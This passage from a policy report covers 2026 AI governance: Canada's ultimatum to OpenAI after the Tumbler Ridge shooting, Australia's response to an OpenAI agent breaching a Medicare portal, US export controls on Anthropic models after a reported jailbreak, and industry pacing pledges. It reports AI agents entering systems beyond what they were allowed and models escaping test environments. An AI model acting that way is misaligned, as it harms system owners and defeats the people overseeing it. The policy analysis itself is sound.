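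So far, the complaint is weaker than it sounds for frontier models. Three states have passed laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Legislators estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could avoid the laws. A company can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours everywhere. California and New York can also accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted.

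The remaining differences may help states that require less. A large developer will probably publish one framework for California, New York and Illinois, so from 2028 the auditors it hires for Illinois will check much the same promises it made to the other two states.

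## Canada and Australia after incidents involving OpenAI

Canada and Australia had both proposed binding rules for AI by 2024, but neither had a general AI law in force at the start of 2026. That year, incidents involving OpenAI led both governments to consider legislation again. Canadian ministers came close to the conditional threat that Halfteck describes when they told one company what to change and warned that they would act if it did not.

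### Canada's voluntary code and lapsed bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. According to Global News' *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026), the act would have required AI companies to monitor their platforms for misuse and take steps to prevent harm. It left much of the detail to later regulations.

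In September 2023, while Parliament was still considering the act, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI that was meant to apply until the act took effect. Signers promised to assess a system's risks, test it before release, publish information about its abilities and limits, and monitor it for harmful uses afterwards. The first signers included BlackBerry, Cohere and Telus, but not OpenAI. Like the White House commitments, the code had no penalties and no body to check compliance.

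The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, ended the parliamentary session, so there was no longer a planned law to follow the code. Mark Carney's government did not revive the bill. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Ottawa would avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", which gave companies that believed him little reason to expect a law.

Neither the code nor Canadian privacy law required a company to tell the police about a dangerous user. Under the privacy law, according to Global News, companies "may" disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm. Each company therefore set its own threshold for telling the police.

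### The Tumbler Ridge ultimatum

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

Ten days later the public learned that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems detected possible misuse, but had not referred her to the police (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a policy brief from McGill University, reports that employees had debated whether to refer her. The company's leadership decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold.

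Solomon summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. He and the ministers of justice, public safety and culture met its representatives on 24 February, and were disappointed that the company had brought no specific proposals. The next day the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said that if changes were not "forthcoming very quickly" the government would make them itself. Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) makes clear that he meant legislation. The ministers also said they wanted to correct the threshold at which a company refers a user to the police.

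OpenAI had good reason to take the threat seriously. The culture minister's department was already working on an online harms bill, to which the government could add rules for chatbots. Opposition parties were complaining that ministers had been too slow, and the Conservatives offered to cooperate on policy. But the ministers had not published a text, specified a penalty or given a date more precise than "very quickly."

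### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI replied on 26 February. In a letter to Solomon, O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, made four commitments:

- **Police referrals.** OpenAI would work with the government and experts to keep strengthening its criteria.
- **Police contacts.** It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked.
- **Users in distress.** ChatGPT would direct them to support services in their own country or region.
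- **Banned users.** The company would improve its detection of people who return after a ban, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use.

The fourth commitment dealt with a second failure. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used another account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

OpenAI made the most important change to its referral criteria before the ultimatum. O'Leary explained that the company had made them more flexible several months earlier, because a user planning violence might not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The ministers' threat cannot have caused this change, though it may have led OpenAI to explain it publicly.

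Solomon welcomed the commitments but complained that they lacked a detailed plan for carrying them out. British Columbia Premier David Eby called them "cold comfort" for the people of Tumbler Ridge and wanted a national standard for police referrals, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to meet AI minister, B.C. premier over safety changes* (2026).

On 4 March Solomon spoke by video with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Much of what Altman agreed to closely matched the letter, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. The minister described some additions in a statement quoted by Ernst in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. He said OpenAI would provide a full report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users and consider how to include Canadian experts on privacy, mental health and policing when it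 reviewed difficult cases.

Solomon had also asked OpenAI to apply its new criteria to cases it had already flagged, and said Altman had confirmed that this was under way. This review could be the most useful of the changes, because it might identify other dangerous users who had not met the old threshold. But an OpenAI spokesperson who described the call to BetaKit did not specifically confirm the review.

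### Attempts to check the changes

Solomon asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, to examine OpenAI's systems and advise him. By 10 April the institute had access to all of the company's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026). Solomon promised accountability and said he had told OpenAI to protect children "or the hammer comes down". The government does not appear to have published the report by early December.

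Access to OpenAI's written protocols is more than the public gets, but it is not enough to check whether the company follows them. The institute would also need to see a sample of flagged conversations and what OpenAI decided to do about each one. It would need to know how many old cases OpenAI had reviewed and how many of those it had then reported to the police.

In September the American magazine Mother Jones published details of the attacker's alleged conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom. Solomon's office said he had not previously known about the specific conversations (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT interactions*).

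This exposed a weakness in the ultimatum. In February the ministers had concentrated on police referrals because OpenAI had disclosed that it made none. If the magazine's account is accurate, the chatbot's answers were a separate failing, which OpenAI's letter addressed only with a general promise to work on de-escalation. A government that relies on a company's account of an incident may ask the company to fix the wrong problem, or only one of several.

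British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and in October the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI may have good legal grounds, but the dispute shows that a company may be willing to disclose much less than its public commitments suggest. The province has also hired law firms in Vancouver and California to explore ways to hold OpenAI liable. Its attorney general has asked Ottawa to amend the criminal law to ensure accountability for AI, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports.

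### Bill C-34 and police referrals

The federal government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, or Bill C-34, on 10 June, fifteen weeks after Fraser's warning. The government's backgrounder describes new duties for social media and chatbot services (Government of Canada, 2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would audit the companies, order them to comply and impose financial penalties. The government justifies the bill partly on the grounds that voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace with online harms (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*).

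The shooting probably helped bring chatbots into the bill. Officials were already preparing online harms legislation when it happened, and in April Solomon still did not say directly whether the bill would cover chatbots. On the day ministers met OpenAI, Owen and Hayes had urged the government to include chatbots.

*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would require chatbots to immediately interrupt a conversation if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. Chatbot companies would also have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that their chatbots will encourage violence. This second duty comes closer to addressing the failing that Mother Jones described than anything OpenAI promised in February.

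But the bill does not expressly require a company to notify the police. It must submit a digital safety plan that includes the number of times it has notified them and the criteria, "if any", it uses to decide whether to do so. A company could therefore comply by stating that it has no criteria. The Seoul commitments had a similar gap on outside testing.

Ministers had threatened to legislate on police referrals, then introduced a bill that, at least for now, lets companies decide when to make them. The threat may have worked. OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals and promised to keep improving them, so ministers may have seen less need for a legal duty. But other chatbot companies had not necessarily done the same, and the bill would let them set their own thresholds.

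Another explanation is that a legal duty would have threatened users' privacy. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive, which can be deadly in the wrong hands. That is a stronger argument for regulating what chatbots say than for reporting users to the police. A low reporting threshold could also expose many harmless people. If one in 1,000 flagged users were planning an attack, reporting them all would send the police the conversations of 999 other people for each attacker.

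The question remains open because the bill allows regulations to add measures for users who express violent intentions. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

In early December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, which expected to consider amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) notes that the government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments succeed. Much of the debate has been about a different part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

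Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative MP who cited the government's estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months, or more, after the bill passes to start making rules and orders. If Parliament passed the bill in April 2027, the regulator would start between April and October 2028 at the earliest, more than two years after ministers demanded quick changes.

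### Australia drops its mandatory guardrails

On the same day in September 2024, the Australian government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a proposal for a law based on it. The standard's ten "guardrails" called for organisations that develop or use AI to make someone accountable for it, manage risks, test and monitor systems, keep humans in control, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and keep records.

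The proposed law would have made nine of the ten guardrails compulsory, in essentially the same form, for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. It would have replaced the tenth, which was to consult the people affected by an organisation's systems, with a requirement that organisations have their compliance assessed. A company that followed the voluntary standard would therefore have done much of the work needed to comply with the law.

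In its National AI Plan of December 2025, Australia's government abandoned the proposed guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators. It also chose to set up an AI Safety Institute to study risks and advise those regulators. The Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, had earlier recommended pausing work on the guardrails. Companies could still follow the voluntary guidance, but those that had waited to see whether a law would pass had saved money.

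### The Medicare breach

Six months later, on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The company was running the agent internally on a task about medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent obtained some non-public files. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data were aggregated statistics and that no individual's medical data had been accessed, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

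The delay in reporting the breach caused more political trouble than the loss of data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to Parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
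| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister's public disclosure is reported in Australia | 97 |

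OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent test and training runs, so it may not have known about the breach for most of the first 54 days. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell anyone in the Australian government. The government took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

These delays call for different remedies. A duty to report an incident soon after discovery, like those in California and New York, could shorten the 29 days but not the 54 days before discovery. To shorten those, a company would have to monitor its agents closely enough to notice a breach when it happens. The government was responsible for the last nine days.

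Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, revealed the breach while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He complained to Altman about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). He said publicly that it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also called for global safeguards on AI. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) adds that experts wanted stronger regulation in Australia. A government taskforce began to investigate whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether existing laws were adequate.

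### Australia plans a regulator

On 10 November, eleven months after dropping the mandatory guardrails, the Australian government announced that it would legislate. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans an AI safety regulator and mandatory safety and security protections. Companies could face significant penalties if they breached these protections, refused independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or failed to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents.

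The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review it had ordered after the breach. One was to consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory violations and a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A developer could commit this offence if its model did something harmful that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would find this easier to prove than that someone at the company intended the harm. Albanese did not directly answer reporters who asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

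The plan does not define "rapidly", which could mean hours or weeks, and the government has not published the full review. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test advanced models and investigate serious incidents. Ministers expect to introduce the legislation in 2027.

Albanese did not offer to hold off on legislation if OpenAI improved its conduct. Like the White House's warning in 2023, his announcement therefore gives companies little reason to change voluntarily to avoid a law. It does give them a reason to lobby over the law's contents, and perhaps to prepare for it early.

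### Whether the incidents brought faster or narrower action

Both governments acted faster after these incidents than they had before. Canada's earlier AI bill lapsed after two and a half years, whereas C-34 followed the ultimatum within fifteen weeks. Australia took fifteen months to decide against its guardrails, then announced a regulator less than seven weeks after disclosing the Medicare breach. But neither government had a new law in force by early December 2026. California, without an incident of this kind, took only a year to go from vetoing SB 1047 to signing a law on frontier models.

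OpenAI acted faster than either government. It made its Canadian commitments two days after meeting the ministers, who had told it which practice they objected to. A general warning, such as the White House's in 2023, gives a company less to respond to. The drawback of moving so quickly was that the ministers were negotiating before they knew what ChatGPT had told the attacker.

The incidents also influenced what each government proposed to regulate. C-34's chatbot rules apply to services available to the public in Canada, so they would not cover an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Australia's planned reporting duty covers cybersecurity incidents, which would not normally include a user's conversations about violence. Its proposed mandatory protections and independent checks are broader and could address dangers unrelated to Medicare.

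Australia planned a broader law for frontier labs than Canada did, although the incident in Australia was much less harmful. The target was the government's own computer systems, which may have made ministers more willing to act, and they had a recent proposal to return to. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed other incidents involving agents over the preceding summer, so the government might have changed course even without the Medicare breach.

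Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, particularly when both involve the same company in the same year. Ministers also responded forcefully in both, so the cases do not show how often an incident leads to a credible threat. Estimating that would require also counting the incidents after which ministers did nothing and those that companies never disclosed.

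## US government action in 2026 under existing powers

In 2026 the United States, like Canada and Australia, had no national law on frontier models. But in June the Commerce Department used a 2018 export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within hours. That autumn the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded that Anthropic and OpenAI hand over documents about safety incidents.

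### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their major models before and after release. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the testing continued. Many of the other leading labs later agreed to testing too, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

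The institute thought agreements of this kind were enough. In its view, labs could give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, and the government could respond to threats through existing channels. It warned that a later administration would use even a well-meant regulatory choke point as a tool of political power. But it is unclear what officials could do through existing channels if they found a model dangerous and the company wanted to release it anyway.

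### The June executive order

The White House began considering a larger role in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump postponed a signing ceremony for the order in May because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed it as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

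The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" within 60 days. It would work like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The benchmarks are classified.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
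3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Many summaries instead describe them as the period before public release. The test for coverage also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

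The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what that section authorises. Other clauses preserve agencies' existing legal powers and establish that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model under export law, and the developer could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

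Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without relying on a statute. Trump's order did not rely on one, but the Commerce Department relied on a statute ten days after he signed the order.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had tested the model and approved its release.

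Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick prohibiting it from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

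Anthropic and the administration give different accounts of what led to the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to all frontier labs would essentially halt their new releases.

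David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, described a much more serious flaw that could make a cyberweapon work. In his account, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. The government has not published the evidence that would show which account is right.

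Anthropic's senior executives then negotiated with Lutnick. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. DW cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Lutnick said he lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. In his 26 June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but he gave no details.

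Halfteck describes threats made before a company acts, but here the government imposed the restriction first and then lifted it in return for new promises. Those promises are harder for outsiders to check than the Seoul commitments, because the companies at least published the Seoul text.

Anthropic had also done much of what governments had been asking labs to do since 2023. It said that the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had helped to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. It still received an order three days after launch. Other labs may conclude that voluntary testing does little to lower p1, the chance of government action if they cooperate in the earlier inequality.

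### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to make its next model, GPT-5.6, widely available in late June. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to limit the release. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI started with 20 partners, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

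| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence under export law | Asked the company to limit the release |
| When it acted | Three days after Fable's public launch | Before the public launch |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Civil and criminal penalties | None |
| Who had access during the restrictions | Nobody outside Anthropic at first, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners |
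| Time until the government lifted its restrictions | 18 days | 12 days |

OpenAI said it had agreed to the limited preview at the government's request, but did not think this kind of access process "should become the long-term default". Officials had not publicly threatened OpenAI, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which could have given it a reason to cooperate. Suppose a limited release costs a lab $5 million a day and a forced withdrawal costs $20 million a day. Twelve days of limited release would cost $60 million, and an 18-day withdrawal $360 million. If the lab expects no withdrawal order as long as it cooperates, accepting the limits has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of an order would otherwise be more than one in six.

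OpenAI might have accepted some limits even without fear of an order. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). But *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected limits this severe.

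### Is this licensing in practice?

In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system for AI models. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his longer version of the argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration now determines what standards powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He accepts that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but thinks no president should hold such power alone.

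The administration says it works with companies voluntarily and opposes burdensome regulation. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that the government was conducting oversight of AI models, saying such "overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Lutnick used an existing power, though he may have exceeded its limits. Under export rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

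Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal difficulties with restricting access to the model. The rule that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted access for all foreign nationals. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the US counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. Someone who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover. It could argue that foreign labs can use a model's answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. But it has previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

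Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. But he points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the directive on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

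It is also unclear who decides. Under the executive order, the NSA's director determines which models are covered and the commerce secretary is only consulted. Yet Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter to Anthropic, and White House offices made the request to OpenAI. The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing models for this purpose. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* who could restore access to Anthropic's models (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). More than six weeks later, five senators were still asking which officials make such decisions.

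The senators also asked what notice, chance to reply and right of appeal a company has. No public document gives a full answer. A company can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, but a lawsuit may take months while its best model is off the market. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set by statute. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes one body to evaluate models and a separate, narrow emergency power to restrict them. Officials would have to give written reasons and observe strict time limits, and courts could review their decisions.

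Much of the framework remains secret. The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Officials later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

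The government has good reasons to keep some of its review framework secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn from them. Those reasons do not justify hiding who makes decisions or how a company can challenge them. Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

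Conner's description fits Anthropic literally, because the company needed a licence for 18 days, but it fits the other labs less well. No law requires OpenAI to get permission before a release, and a normal licensing system has published criteria, an application procedure and a way to appeal. Labs face something closer to a veto, which officials can use before or after a release without having to publish their reasons. In September the White House asked labs to let US agencies test new models before British agencies do, and no statute required the labs to agree to that either.

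This veto is a more credible threat than most of those in the earlier cases, because the government has already used it and can use it again without Congress. But it does not enforce the companies' own safety promises. Lutnick did not accuse Anthropic of breaking one, and a lab could break several without giving the Commerce Department a reason to act.

### How the FTC can reach a voluntary promise

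Consumer protection law can apply to those promises more directly, and California is already relying on a state version in its suit against OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. A lab could therefore break the law by falsely telling customers that it tests its models.

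The FTC has long used this approach against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2012 Facebook settled such charges by accepting an FTC order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so a lab would probably face a large penalty only if it later violated an FTC order.

Many safety promises are too vague to support a deception case, a problem that California's attorney general also faces under SB 53. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which would be easier with a hospital choosing a supplier than with someone using a free chatbot to plan meals. It is also harder to accuse a company of deception if it openly withdraws a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

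### The subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September 2026, amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of privacy policies.

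The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, since investigators would need to compare what the companies told customers with the companies' own records. The FTC also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors.

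By early December the FTC had not announced a lawsuit or settlement with either company over these incidents, and it may not do so for a long time. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the agency's 2023 investigation into whether ChatGPT violated consumer protection law was still open two years later. California, by contrast, sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after serving its own subpoena.

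## The September 2026 pledges to slow down and admit outside evaluators

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took two finished models off the market but did not affect how fast labs were building the next ones. Lab employees brought up the pace of development in July. By the end of September, the leaders of the largest American labs had called for slower development and promised President Trump that they would bring in outside evaluators.

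### The employees' letter

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control AI systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

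The signers wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted labs to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

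The letter had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The think tank IFP later put the number at over 1,300. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but the letter did not commit their companies to anything.

### Amodei's essay and its endorsements

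Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached outside systems from test environments. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned. By the second week of September, members of Congress were urging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session to act on AI.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 3,800 words. He argued that without pacing there was a risk of disaster, such as rogue agents taking over the entire internet, which he thought could happen in as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours:

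- Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote that "Dario is right".
- Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public that year.
- Demis Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but that the details needed working through.

None of these statements included a date, a measure of speed or the name of a model the company would hold back. Altman's decision on the stock market listing was the most concrete, but a company can stay private and still develop AI as fast as before.

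Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. When he wrote, the midterm elections were 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. The chance of a law if companies did nothing, p0 in the earlier inequality, had risen. That could explain why so many rivals spoke up on the same day, though many of their senior researchers had already signed the July letter, when Congress was paying less attention.

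### What Anthropic promised and what it asked of others

In June Amodei had complained that political institutions were far too slow for AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared them to Treebeard, the tree in The Lord of the Rings who takes a whole day to say hello. His September plan included something Anthropic could do without waiting for them. Its main parts differ in who has to act:

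1. **Anthropic alone.** The company would admit embedded evaluators, who could watch models take shape in training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees.
2. **Labs in democracies together.** They would pace the development of the most capable models. Amodei accepted a limit on this, because if American labs slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.
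3. **Authoritarian governments, mainly China's.** A safety regime would fully work only if they took part too.

The size of the lead limits how long the second part can last. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. After a year, the Americans would have made six months of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead would be gone. The lead would last longer if Chinese labs partly depend on learning from American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too.

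Only the pledge to admit outside evaluators is a voluntary commitment in the usual sense, a promise that one company can keep or break. In later announcements, Anthropic has described its commitment in the essay as independent assessment of its models and safety practices. Slowing down was a proposal that depended on others, so an outsider cannot accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise if it continues at full speed.

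### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term used in the accord's title. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

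The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
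2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

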